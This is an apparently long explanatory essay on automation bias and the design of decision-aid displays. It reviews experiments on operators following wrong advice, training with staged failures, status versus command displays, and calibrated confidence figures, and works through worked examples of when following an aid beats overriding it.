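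The example is convincing because the officer knows what the system's data lack. If he did not, the same decision would look reasonable. A little arithmetic shows why following a system against one's own reading can be the better bet. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time, and an operator misreads a gauge one time in ten. Over 1,000 diagnoses, she will see a contradiction in 95 cases where the aid is right and she has misread the gauge, and in 45 cases where the aid is wrong and she has read it correctly:

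| | Aid right | Aid wrong | Share in which the aid is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All diagnoses | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| Her first reading contradicts the aid | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| Her second reading contradicts it too | 9.5 | 40.5 | 81% |

If one reading contradicts the aid, the aid is still more likely to be right than wrong. If a second reading also contradicts it, the aid is very probably wrong, assuming the operator's two misreadings would be independent. Her best response to a contradiction is therefore to check the reading again. The people in the 56-person experiment who slowed down over the readings and caught the false diagnosis may have been doing this. An operator can't recheck a value if the interface shows it only once or only in summary.

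Deferring to the aid is harder to defend in AutoCAMS than in this example, because the participants were well trained and the readings unequivocally contradicted the aid. But only one person out of 88 clearly saw the contradiction and deferred anyway.

Better evidence of strong bias comes from a trust game in a 2024 study by Klingbeil and others, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues. Participants judged from another player's record whether that player would cooperate, and then received advice. Among those who had judged cooperation very unlikely, 6% of the control group cooperated anyway. When advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to cooperate, 44% did. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. The label evidently mattered more to participants than the evidence they had just assessed, although players in a laboratory game have much less at stake than clinicians.

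### Training with failures

The 88-person experiment also tested whether people check more carefully after they have seen the aid fail. Half the participants met a false diagnosis at the very start of the session. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the final false one:

| | 5 correct diagnoses beforehand | 20 correct diagnoses beforehand | Total who followed the final false diagnosis |
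|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 |

A single earlier failure reduced the share of people who followed the false diagnosis from about 20% to 5%. A longer run of correct diagnoses made no significant difference, contrary to what the researchers expected. In the longer sessions, people who had experienced an early failure completed 97.4% of the necessary checks, compared with 92.0% for the others.

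Their trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking just as thoroughly once it had recovered. An organisation that surveys its operators about their trust in a tool may therefore not learn how carefully they check it.

People can learn quite a narrow lesson from a failure. In the companion study, Bahner and colleagues warned all participants that the aid might fail, but only half experienced failures in training, when the aid gave no alarm for two of ten faults. In the main session, that half watched the system more closely during quiet periods. The first time the aid missed a fault, 18% of them missed it too, compared with 80% of those who had only been warned. The second time, the rates were almost the same (18% and 22%), presumably because the others had by then learned the same lesson.

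People who had experienced missed alarms followed the false diagnosis about as often as the other group. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, people trained with false diagnoses checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when the aid reported no problem. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include a failure of each function that people rely on. For a child-welfare tool, that might mean separate exercises in which the score is too high, too low, or missing.

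Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier studies, are more pessimistic. They report that automation bias affects both novices and experts, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. The AutoCAMS results are compatible with this if "prevent" means eliminate, since two people followed the final false diagnosis despite having already encountered one. But a fall from nine people to two is a large improvement for such a simple measure. It is unclear how long the improvement lasts, because these sessions took a few hours, while an operator at work may go for months without noticing a failure.

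This kind of training also works only if operators have readings to check. Experiencing a failure led AutoCAMS participants to check the readings more carefully, and they could tell from the readings when the aid was wrong. Operators with hidden inputs and no other relevant information can learn only that the tool sometimes fails, which may lead them to override it more often but no more accurately.

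### Warnings and condensed scores in personnel selection

Giving people a written warning is easier than staging a failure. *Check the box!* (2023) describes an experiment on whether warnings make people check an AI system's assessments of job applicants. The 93 participants, 90% of them full-time students, played personnel managers. For each of two posts, they used a dashboard to choose five of ten applicants. The dashboard's first screen summarised each applicant's suitability, a second level gave details of education, experience and personality, and a third contained the transcript of the applicant's conversation with a chatbot.

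The researchers planted three errors in each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only on the second level.

One group received basic instructions. Another also read that similar systems had made errors and that participants should check all the relevant information. A third read that data protection law made them responsible for checking the assessment and that they would have to explain their decisions afterwards. Within each group, half saw a single percentage for each applicant on the first screen, and the other half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

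The warning about errors increased checking somewhat. In the first task, people who had read it visited about 15 pages of second-level detail, compared with 8 in the group with basic instructions. In the second task, the significant differences were all on the third level, where the warned group spent 32 seconds on the chatbot transcripts and the basic group spent 15. The extra checking could not have exposed the planted errors. People who read the warning knew to check but not where to look, whereas AutoCAMS participants had learned which readings mattered.

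It did not significantly improve their choices either. In the first task, they picked 4.4 of the five best applicants on average, compared with 4.1 in the group with basic instructions. In the second, both groups averaged between 4.4 and 4.5. These high scores left little room to improve, so a harder task might have revealed a benefit. The reminder of legal responsibility had no significant effect on either checking or choices.

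People who had read about errors rated their own performance higher. This may reflect more checking rather than false confidence. Two of the four questions behind the rating asked whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's assessments unchecked, and people who had checked more would score higher on those.

Across all groups, people who spent more time on the second level chose better applicants. However, people who check more may be more able or more interested in the task, and the warning increased some kinds of checking without measurably improving decisions.

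In *Check the box!*, people whose first screen showed a single percentage spent less time on it than people shown less condensed data (about 106 seconds instead of 181 in the first task), but they checked the other levels just as much and chose equally well. Condensing the first screen apparently did no harm as long as the details were one click away. These results do not support the abstract's recommendation to give people less condensed data to reduce automation bias and improve decisions. Nobody had to decide from the percentage alone, so the results do not cover interfaces that remove the details altogether.

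### Clinicians with the evidence in front of them

Most of the people in these experiments were students doing an unfamiliar job, but studies in medicine suggest that clinical training does not remove the problem. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Lyell and others, in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated electronic system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice from the software increased commission errors by 65.8% and omission errors by 33.3%, compared with having no software support. Participants made commission errors partly because they looked up less of the information that could have verified the advice. Jovchevski and colleagues treat this reduced checking as a sign of weak automation bias.

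In a 2025 study by Rosbach and others, experts sometimes accepted wrong AI advice, and failure to look at the evidence is an unlikely explanation. Twenty-eight trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, both on their own and with AI advice. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with advice, they adopted a recommendation that contradicted their independent assessment. The change made the estimate more accurate in 29 cases. In the other 38, about 7% of all estimates made with advice, wrong advice overturned a correct assessment. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

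Jovchevski and colleagues classify the 38 reversals as strong automation bias. But the experts also replaced their own assessment with the system's in the 29 helpful changes, and they may have had no way to tell the two kinds of case apart.

In the heart-sound experiment, people with medical training also followed wrong advice about evidence they could examine themselves. Participants followed 42% of the advice in the last block, when all of it was wrong. Comparing this figure with the 7% in the pathology study cannot show which group was better at resisting wrong advice, because the 7% was calculated differently. It is a share of all estimates made with advice, including good advice, and it counts only cases in which the expert had first been right on her own.

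## Whether a display should state a condition or recommend an action

The diagnostic aid in the Berlin experiments named a fault, and its users could check that diagnosis against the readings. Many decision-support systems show only what to do. In Allegheny, a screener who sees a score of 17 still has to decide how to respond, whereas one who sees "high-risk protocol" is given a default decision. An instruction saves the operator time, but she has less to check it against if she doesn't know which condition prompted it.

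### Status, command and constraint displays

A status display shows the operator what condition the system has detected and leaves her to work out the response. A command display shows the recommended response. A constraint display shows which responses are workable and where their limits lie, and leaves the choice to her. *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight* (Friesen, Borst and colleagues, 2022) traces constraint displays to ecological interface design, an approach meant to make the limits on an operator's actions easy to see.

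Ice on an aircraft shows how much the choice can matter. Ice on the wings can make them stall, meaning that they lose lift, and the pilot recovers by lowering the nose and adding power. Ice on the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back, can make the nose drop suddenly, and the usual recovery is almost the reverse. The three displays might present the second problem like this:

| Display | What the pilot might see | What she still has to work out |
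|---|---|---|
| Status | "Ice on the tailplane" | How to recover |
| Command | "Pull back, raise the flaps" | Nothing, unless she doubts the instruction |
| Constraint | A chart of speeds and flap settings with the unsafe combinations shaded | Which safe combination to use |

A pilot who sees "ice on the tailplane" can compare that with how the aircraft is handling. If she sees only "pull back", she must first guess which condition the system has detected, and several conditions may lead to the same instruction. A command can also be wrong because the system detected the wrong condition or because it chose the wrong response to the right one. A display that states only the condition avoids the second error, but the pilot may then choose the wrong response herself, and she may do so more often than the system would when she has only seconds to decide.

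*How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* (Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, 2025) divides a decision into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. In these terms, a status display automates the analysis, and a command display also automates the selection. With a command display, the person starts from the system's answer and reasons backwards to see whether it makes sense, which can bias her judgment. The paper describes an alternative that presents evidence for and against each hypothesis but recommends none. An icing display of this kind would list signs of ice on the tail beside signs of ice on the wings. The paper's argument is conceptual, and it accepts that a high degree of automation may be better when time is short or little is at stake.

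### Pilots in simulated ice

In 2001, Sarter and Schroeder published an experiment that compared status and command displays. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in which they encountered ice. Nine had a status display, nine had a command display, and nine had no aid. The displays were sometimes wrong. The researchers also varied how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice began to form, and whether the pilot was using the autopilot.

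Pilots with either display handled the ice better than pilots without one when the aid was accurate, but worse when it was inaccurate. The drop in performance was especially large with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable.

Pilots who ignored a wrong aid should have done about as well as pilots who had none. Doing worse means that the aid led pilots away from better decisions they could have made by themselves. The result for unfamiliar conditions fits the informational argument, because a pilot who doesn't know how an aircraft behaves with ice on its tail has little to check the display against.

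Each pilot experienced the different icing conditions but used only one display, so the comparison between displays is based on nine people per group. The Berlin results also make this comparison harder to interpret, because the versions of the aid that listed or carried out the repair did not mislead significantly more people than the version that gave only a diagnosis. With 14 people per version, that experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. But all three versions kept the diagnosis on the screen, and perhaps an instruction does little harm unless it replaces the statement of the condition.

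### Helicopter routes around bad weather

The helicopter experiment by Friesen and colleagues makes that explanation look incomplete, because its command display hid nothing. Eight pilots flew a simulated helicopter to three targets in a fixed order. They had to avoid circular areas of bad weather and take the shortest safe route, with enough reserve fuel for four extra kilometres. Each pilot flew two courses with each of three displays:

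- The *baseline display* was a map of the helicopter, the targets and the bad weather.
- The *advisory display*, a form of command display, showed the same map with one suggested route, the shortest safe one with no more than one turn.
- The *constraint display* marked where the pilot could safely turn. It also drew ellipses around the direct path, each of which stood for one more kilometre of flying.

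On the second leg of each course, the pilots met a situation that the software could not handle. In one course, the shortest route ran through a gap between two areas of bad weather. It needed two turns, and the software considered only routes with one. In the other, new bad weather appeared on the map, but the software left it out of its calculations, so the suggested route ran straight through it. The pilots chose the best route this often:

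| Situation on the second leg | Baseline | Advisory | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between two areas of bad weather | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| New bad weather left out by the software | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Both | 14 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 14 of 16 |

Every pilot found the gap on the plain map. The advisory display also showed the gap, but it included a line leading around the weather, and six of the eight pilots missed the gap or passed it up. In the second situation, no pilot followed the line into bad weather, but half kept to the suggested direction and added a detour around the new obstacle, although the other way round was shorter. Friesen and colleagues think that pilots used the wrong suggestion as a starting point for the next route because this took less effort than planning a new one.

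The detour also affected pilots' judgments about fuel. Before the leg with the new weather, three of seven pilots with the advisory display wrongly predicted that their fuel would last to the next target. All three had chosen the longer route. One pilot made this mistake with the constraint display, and none did with the plain map. The researchers left out the eighth pilot's predictions because of a problem with how that pilot handled the controls.

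Pilots nevertheless preferred the advisory display and rated it highly even for situations in which its advice was plainly wrong. Most did not realise they had chosen a worse route. Because operators cannot report options they never noticed, a company that chose among these displays by asking its pilots would probably have picked the one that led to the worst decisions.

The sample is small, and 16 decisions by eight pilots are weaker evidence than 16 decisions by different pilots. The difference between displays was statistically significant for the gap, but not for the new weather once the researchers corrected for running several tests. The pilots also had little time to learn two unfamiliar displays. Their mistakes added distance and used extra fuel, but they avoided the more dangerous error of entering the weather. The experiment is fairly good evidence that a suggested route can keep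 pilots from seeing a better one, but much weaker evidence about safety.

It also gives only limited support to constraint displays, which did no better than the plain map. Pilots said the constraint display was hard to learn and added to their workload, and some never used it to set a turning point. Its main advantage over a recommended route was that part of it remained useful after a failure. When new weather appeared, the area marked as safe was wrong, but the ellipses still correctly showed how much distance a detour would add.

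Layton, Smith and McCoy reported a similar effect in 1994, in a study of airline pilots who planned routes around storms. Their software could suggest a route, but it ignored uncertainty in the weather forecast. Pilots who saw its suggestion were more likely to choose a poor route than pilots who had to work out their own. Airline pilots routinely allow for storms that may move, so the suggestion probably replaced a judgment that these pilots could have made.

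A command display can therefore weaken oversight in two ways. It may hide the condition, which a designer can correct by showing it. It may also give the operator an answer before she has formed her own, and access to the inputs does not prevent that. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes this second problem using a distinction by Baum and Laux. An overseer and a system are complementary if each reaches a judgment independently, and hybrid if the overseer's judgment partly consists of what the system has shown her. A pilot who plans a detour from the software's line has a hybrid judgment, and she will find it hard to notice that the line itself goes the wrong way.

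Designers could try to keep the two judgments separate by asking for the operator's decision before showing the system's. Holmberg and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because she must still make sense of the system's answer afterwards. Asking for the decision first brought no overall improvement in the heart-sound experiment.

### How much detail an overseer can use

Status displays can hide decisive inputs too. "Ice on the tailplane" is a summary of sensor readings, and a pilot who sees only the summary cannot tell whether one of the sensors has failed. A display's level of abstraction is how much it condenses the underlying data. A command is more abstract than a diagnosis, which is more abstract than the readings. The personnel-selection experiment suggested that condensing the first screen does little harm if the details are one click away. Showing all the details at once has a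 different drawback, because it gives the operator more to read.

An AI agent that operates a computer for its user often leaves a trace, a step-by-step record of its reasoning and actions. Grunde-McLaughlin et al. (2026) ran three user studies on such traces and found the usual ones cumbersome to check. They designed a new interface that reduced the time participants spent finding errors, which could let an overseer review more cases in a day. Participants also became more confident in their decisions, but their final accuracy did not improve meaningfully. In the helicopter experiment, too, people felt good about using a display that did not lead them to better decisions.

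When people have too little time to read everything, they need to know where to look. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, people with a background in computer science or psychology oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they focused on borderline grades or on mistakes they had learned to expect from the system.

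These preferences suggest another use for status information. An interface could show that an answer is near the boundary between two grades, or is of a type the system often grades wrongly, instead of recommending a grade more forcefully. The overseer would then spend her 15 seconds differently. The workshops did not measure whether this would catch more errors, and it would not help her catch an error that looks like an ordinary case.

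In a later three-month study, the same research group, Faas and colleagues, followed eight tutors who used an oversight interface in their jobs to review conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. After hearing the tutors' complaints, the researchers made six changes to the interface. Tutors welcomed a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a feature for sharing cases with one another.

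After the changes, the tutors were still unsure whether their corrections made any difference. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before it changed the assistant that students used, so the team used it to update the model only once. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface cannot make up for a missing link between what overseers do and what happens next. The study examined how the work felt, so it cannot show whether the tutors caught more errors. But the missing link probably matters for accuracy too. The helicopter pilots who passed up the gap could not learn from the display that a shorter route existed, and an operator who never learns which of her decisions were wrong has little chance to adjust how readily she follows commands.

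### What commands do well

Commands are useful when there is no time to reason. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues give the example of an alert that recommends a rapid change of course to avoid a mid-air collision. A pilot who paused to interpret a description of the traffic might act too late.

They also compared two kinds of help in an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. The players completed full games under three conditions. In some games, *action signals* revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, *attention signals* marked the same moments as important but recommended nothing. In the rest, the players had no help. An attention signal leaves the decision to the player, as a status display does, but it contains less information than a status display because it does not describe what is critical about the position.

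Players did better with either action signals or attention signals than with no help. Action signals improved the immediate move the most, but in the moves that followed, players who had received one made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Poulidis and colleagues suggest that the ready-made answer interrupted players' thinking and reduced their effort, leaving them unprepared for the next position. Attention signals improved the immediate move less, but players also played better afterwards.

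The advice in this experiment was highly accurate, so the later mistakes show that even a correct command can lead to errors afterward. A chess player has to play on from a move she may not understand, and a clinician who starts a treatment on a system's recommendation must likewise manage it for a week. This is less true of a screener, who passes the family to an investigator and takes the next call.

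The benefit of attention signals also depended on skill. Expert players gained more than 70% as much from attention signals as from action signals, while less experienced players gained less and often needed more explicit guidance. This is a problem for designers because the operators who benefit most from being told what to do are likely to be the least able to recognise a wrong instruction.

The helicopter pilots also did some things better with advice. On the course without new weather, seven pilots each predicted twice per display whether their fuel would last to the end. Of the 14 predictions for each display, four were too optimistic with the plain map, five with the constraint display, and none with the advisory display, which calculated the extra distance for them.

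### How reliable the advice must be

Whether a command display is worthwhile depends on how often its advice is right, how much it helps then, and how much it hurts otherwise. Suppose that pilots without an aid handle 80% of icing encounters well, and that the two displays change this as follows. All the figures are invented, but they follow the pattern that Sarter and Schroeder found:

| | Handled well when advice is right | Handled well when advice is wrong |
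|---|---|---|
| No aid | 80% | 80% |
| Status display | 92% | 60% |
| Command display | 98% | 30% |

Let *r* be the share of advice that is right. Let *G* be the gain from the command display when the advice is right, in percentage points, and *L* the loss when it is wrong, both measured against some alternative. The command display is better when *r* · *G* is greater than (1 − *r*) · *L*, which means when

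*r* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

Compared with no aid, the command display gains 18 points when its advice is right and loses 50 when it is wrong, so it breaks even when about 74% of its advice is right. Compared with the status display, it gains 6 points and loses 30, so it breaks even at about 83%. The status display breaks even with no aid at only 62.5%.

| Share of advice that is right | No aid | Status display | Command display |
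|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 77.6% |
| 80% | 80.0% | 85.6% | 84.4% |
| 90% | 80.0% | 88.8% | 91.2% |
| 99% | 80.0% | 91.7% | 97.3% |

On these figures, Sarter and Schroeder's condition of perfect reliability is too strict, and a designer should prefer commands once nine in ten are right. But the table gives every badly handled encounter the same weight. A pilot who responds to ice on the tail as if it were on the wings can make the stall worse, whereas a mistake after correct advice may only mean a slow or untidy recovery. If a failure after wrong advice does ten times as much harm as one after correct advice, *L* in the formula rises from 30 to 300. The command display must then be right about 98% of the time to beat the status display.

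The break-even point would be higher still if commands had an effect like the one in the chess experiment. If each correct command makes the pilot's later decisions worse by the equivalent of 3 points, the gain from it falls from 6 points to 3. The break-even point then rises from 83% to about 91%, or from 98% to 99% if failures after wrong advice are also ten times as harmful.

In the helicopter experiment, pilots facing situations that the software could not handle chose the best route 50 percentage points less often with the advisory display than with the plain map. If one leg in ten involved such a situation, the advisory display would have to raise the share of best routes on the other nine by an average of more than 5.6 points to make up for the loss. If one leg in a hundred did, about half a point would be enough. The designer would therefore need to know how often pilots meet such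 situations in service, which a simulator experiment cannot measure because it creates them on purpose.

An average can hide the cases that matter most, as with the dosing software's confidence figures. Suppose an icing aid is right in 99.6% of familiar conditions and 70% of unfamiliar ones, and that 2% of encounters are unfamiliar. In the unfamiliar encounters, pilots would do best with the status display, less well with no aid, and worst with the command display, even though the aid's overall accuracy of 99% seems to favour commands. The real difference might be larger, since Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information did particular damage in unfamiliar conditions.

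A designer could show commands in familiar conditions and only the detected condition in unfamiliar ones. This works only if the system can recognise when a condition is unfamiliar. Another option is to display the system's confidence in each piece of advice, as researchers did in a separate icing experiment, so that the pilot can decide how far to rely on it.

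## Whether showing uncertainty improves overrides

Suppose an icing aid is right 85% of the time. That average is the same on every flight, however good or poor the sensor readings are, so a pilot who knows nothing else can only follow all of the aid's advice or reject all of it. If the aid also shows its confidence in each case, such as 97% for one patch of ice and 60% for the next, she can follow the first recommendation and question the second. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) argue that operators who know only a system's overall reliability cannot decide case by case whether to follow it. This is true unless the operators have independent information.

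### A threshold for following advice

To help an operator decide when to override, a confidence figure has to be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system is right. It also has to vary enough between cases to change what the operator should do. An aid that is right 85% of the time and displays "85%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but the operator can't use the display to tell which recommendations to override.

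How much is enough depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Let *p* be the probability that the advice is right, *W* the cost of following wrong advice, and *F* the cost of a false override. Suppose also that there are only two options, so that rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right decision. Following the advice then costs (1 − *p*) · *W* on average, and overriding it costs *p* · *F*. The operator should follow the advice when (1 − *p*) · *W* is less than *p* · *F*, which means when

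*p* > *W* / (*W* + *F*)

Suppose a hospital pharmacist's dosing software recommends the standard dose. If the patient's kidneys work poorly, that dose is too strong and does 4 units of harm. If they work well and the pharmacist reduces the dose anyway, the drug is less effective, which does 1 unit of harm. She should follow the recommendation when *p*, the probability that it is right, is above 80%. When the software recommends the reduced dose, wrongly following it does 1 unit of harm and wrongly overriding it does 4, so she should use a different cut-off and follow it when *p* is above 20%.

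Now suppose the software makes 1,000 standard-dose recommendations, of which 850 are right. It gives 600 of them 95% confidence and 400 of them 70%, and both figures are calibrated. Checking a patient's kidney function costs 0.3 units of effort and always reveals the right dose:

| What the pharmacist does | Wrong advice followed | False overrides | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything, knowing only the 85% average | 150 | 0 | 600 |
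| Follows at 95%, overrides at 70% | 30 | 280 | 400 |
| Follows at 95%, checks at 70% | 30 | 0 | 240 |

Overriding at 70% is better than following every recommendation, although 280 of her 400 overrides are false. Checking the kidney results is better still. Confidence is most useful here for choosing which cases to check, but she can use it this way only if she has access to those results.

The threshold is lower when an override may not fix the problem. A doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one among many. If overriding wrong advice leads to the right decision only half the time, it prevents half as much harm, and the threshold in this example falls from 80% to 67%. An operator who cannot check the advice should then follow it at 70% confidence.

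### When 90% means 70%

Suppose the software displays a 90% chance of being right for each of 100 standard-dose recommendations, but only 70 are right. The pharmacist follows them all because 90% is above her threshold. She expects 10 wrong doses, for a total loss of 40, but there are 30, for a total loss of 120. Overriding all of them would have resulted in a loss of 70, so the incorrect percentage led her to the worse choice even though she applied the rule correctly.

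If 85 of the 100 had been right, the display would still have been inaccurate, but following the advice would have been the better choice. Miscalibration changes the decision only when the displayed figure and the true one fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

She would also be slow to notice that the displayed 90% was too high. After ten of these recommendations, there is about a 15% chance that she would have seen at most one error, as she would expect if the 90% were accurate. That assumes she learns the outcomes. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2017 finding by Guo and others that modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated, so a hospital should compare displayed confidence with its own records before asking anyone to act on it.

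### Pilots who saw an icing aid's confidence

McGuirl and Sarter tested the effect of displaying a decision aid's confidence. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion-base simulator, using a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle ice. Fifteen pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other 15 saw continually updated information about its confidence.

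The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) adds that these pilots were less prone to automation bias. This is good evidence for displaying an aid's confidence, because a stall is a serious outcome and the pilots were professionals. However, 15 people per group is a small sample.

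Part of the benefit may have come from feeling how the aircraft responded. A pilot who sees low confidence and feels within seconds that the aircraft isn't recovering has two reasons to try something else. Child-welfare screeners don't get feedback that quickly.

Many of the pilots said they rejected all low-confidence advice. Tatasciore and colleagues see this as a problem because the aid was sometimes right when its confidence was low. Under the threshold rule, however, rejecting all such advice is the best policy if its chance of being right is below the threshold and the pilot cannot tell good advice from bad. The threshold may be high when a mistake can cause a stall.

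### Calibrated confidence with no net benefit

Tatasciore and colleagues tested confidence displays on 131 students, who chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions. An aid recommended a vehicle and was right 75% of the time. For 67 of the students, it also labelled each recommendation "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". They knew that these labels meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right, and the aid's actual accuracy matched those figures exactly.

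| | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence shown | 73% | 88% | 1.99 |
| Confidence shown, all missions | 72% | 89% | 1.98 |
| "Somewhat confident" missions | 74% | 87% | 1.87 |
| "Highly confident" missions | 64% | 91% | 1.80 |

The students accepted more advice when the labels showed high confidence, whether the advice was right or wrong. But they became no better at telling right advice from wrong, and the display had no overall effect.

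Participants had little to gain from accepting all the "highly confident" advice. They were right on about 88% of those missions and would have been right on 90% if they had always accepted it, which would have raised their accuracy across all missions by less than one percentage point. They could also check the advice themselves, since in training they had chosen the right vehicle about 83% of the time without help.

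People can also adjust their answers in proportion to an aid's stated confidence and still use that information badly. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009), Spain and Bliss showed 41 students radar images for one second each, followed by an aid's confidence that the image contained a target. With clear images, students reported a target 77% of the time at 75% confidence, 52% at 50%, and 34% at 25%. They also reported targets in 63% of the empty images at 75% confidence, compared with 26% at 25% confidence.

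Spain and Bliss compare these false alarms to automation bias, but even an ideal observer would make more false alarms when a target is more likely, because it should then accept weaker evidence. The students' accuracy is better evidence of a problem. On the reported averages, they were right about 70% of the time at 75% confidence, when always reporting a target would have made them right 75% of the time. They seem to have matched how often they reported a target to the percentage instead of choosing the more likely answer each time.

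### Confidence displays for clinicians

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, to judge whether breast ultrasound images were healthy, benign or malignant, with help from an AI system that was 81% accurate. High confidence scores increased trust but also led to overreliance and lower diagnostic accuracy. Low scores reduced agreement and made clinicians take longer.

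The study's design weakens this result. All the clinicians used the versions of the system in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected their performance. They had to enter their own diagnosis only if they disagreed with the system, so agreeing took less work.

*Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* reports a test on 200 patient records with a language model designed to recognise when the evidence for a diagnosis was insufficient. With the model's help, experts recognised uncertainty 10.7% better and explained it 26.3% better, but their diagnoses were not substantially more accurate.

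When the model disagreed with an expert's first diagnosis, the expert was probably wrong, so the disagreement was a useful warning. Experts were wrong in 28 of the 42 cases where the model's output differed from their first diagnosis, and right in 148 of the 158 where it matched. But disagreement did not supply the right diagnosis, and the experts were more accurate than the model overall.

The person and the system may also find the same cases hard. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied doctors looking for signs of disease in Barrett's esophagus, a condition of the food pipe. When wrong AI guidance led them to change a correct decision, they tended to be less confident, and the AI's assessment was often unstable. Displaying that instability might have warned them, but the study did not test this. Even with a warning, an unsure doctor would have needed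 more evidence, such as from a longer examination.

The pilots in the icing experiment were in a better position than most of these participants. Pilots usually cannot see ice on the tailplane, so the aid's confidence gave them information they could not easily get themselves. They could also try a different recovery and quickly see whether it worked. Similarly, the people in the fact-checking experiment who benefited from seeing the AI's probability could search the web for more evidence. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the experiments differ in many other ways.

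The wording of a warning has limited benefit. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which people accepted fewer answers when the language was hedged but were no more accurate. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or no explanation. The explanations made little difference to people's confidence or stated reliance, but people were more confident when the AI's certainty was high.

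### The operator's own confidence

An operator's confidence in her own judgment may affect whether she overrides a system more than the system's confidence does. In a reasoning task described in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who were least sure of their first answer adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time, compared with 36% for those who were most sure. *AI, Take the Wheel* found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. Similarly, when the 16 participants in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* received recommendations without explanations, those who accepted more of them were less confident in their decisions.

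Relying on advice when unsure makes sense if people's confidence is a good guide to whether they are right. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) used a card game with 703 participants to test what happens when it isn't. Each player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. The player then saw the AI's probability that the card was red and could change the guess.

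The AI's probabilities were calibrated, but each was an average over different piles. Suppose it gives a 60% chance of red for two piles, one 80% red and the other 40% red. In one group, the game selected the visible cards so that the first pile looked less red than it was and the second looked more red. With a bias as strong as the experiment's, the player would on average see more red cards from the 40% pile than from the 80% pile. The visible cards would then mislead her about which pile she had, and the AI's estimate would not correct this because it is 60% for both.

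In two other groups, the visible cards were a better guide to what the AI's figure left out. Among players whose first guess was wrong, these groups ended with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than the misled group. The researchers also adjusted the AI's figures to be accurate at each level of player confidence, which improved decisions by only about 2 percentage points.

A card game exaggerates the problem because the researchers could choose misleading evidence. But an out-of-date kidney test can mislead in a similar way, because a normal result from last year reassures the pharmacist about the patients whose kidneys have failed since. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that, in some situations, even a rational person cannot make the best decisions using an AI's calibrated confidence if it is poorly aligned with her own.

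Adjusting the system to the operator's confidence assumes that her confidence is stable. In a randomised experiment, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's confidence, and that this effect could persist after the AI was removed. Immediate feedback on whether their decisions were correct reduced the effect. An operator who rarely learns the outcomes of her decisions may gradually lose her own sense of when to doubt the system.

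### Lists of possible answers

A prediction set is a list of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. To build one, a hospital measures how implausible the model found the correct diagnosis in each of a group of past cases. It then chooses a cut-off that would have kept about 90% of those correct diagnoses. For a new patient, the system lists every diagnosis that is plausible enough to meet the cut-off. An easy case might produce only "benign", while a hard one might produce "benign or malignant".

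The length of the list shows how uncertain the system is, but the threshold rule requires a probability. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a prediction set does not indicate which of its members are more credible. The set "benign or malignant" might mean 50% each or a much more lopsided split, and a doctor may want to act differently in the two cases.

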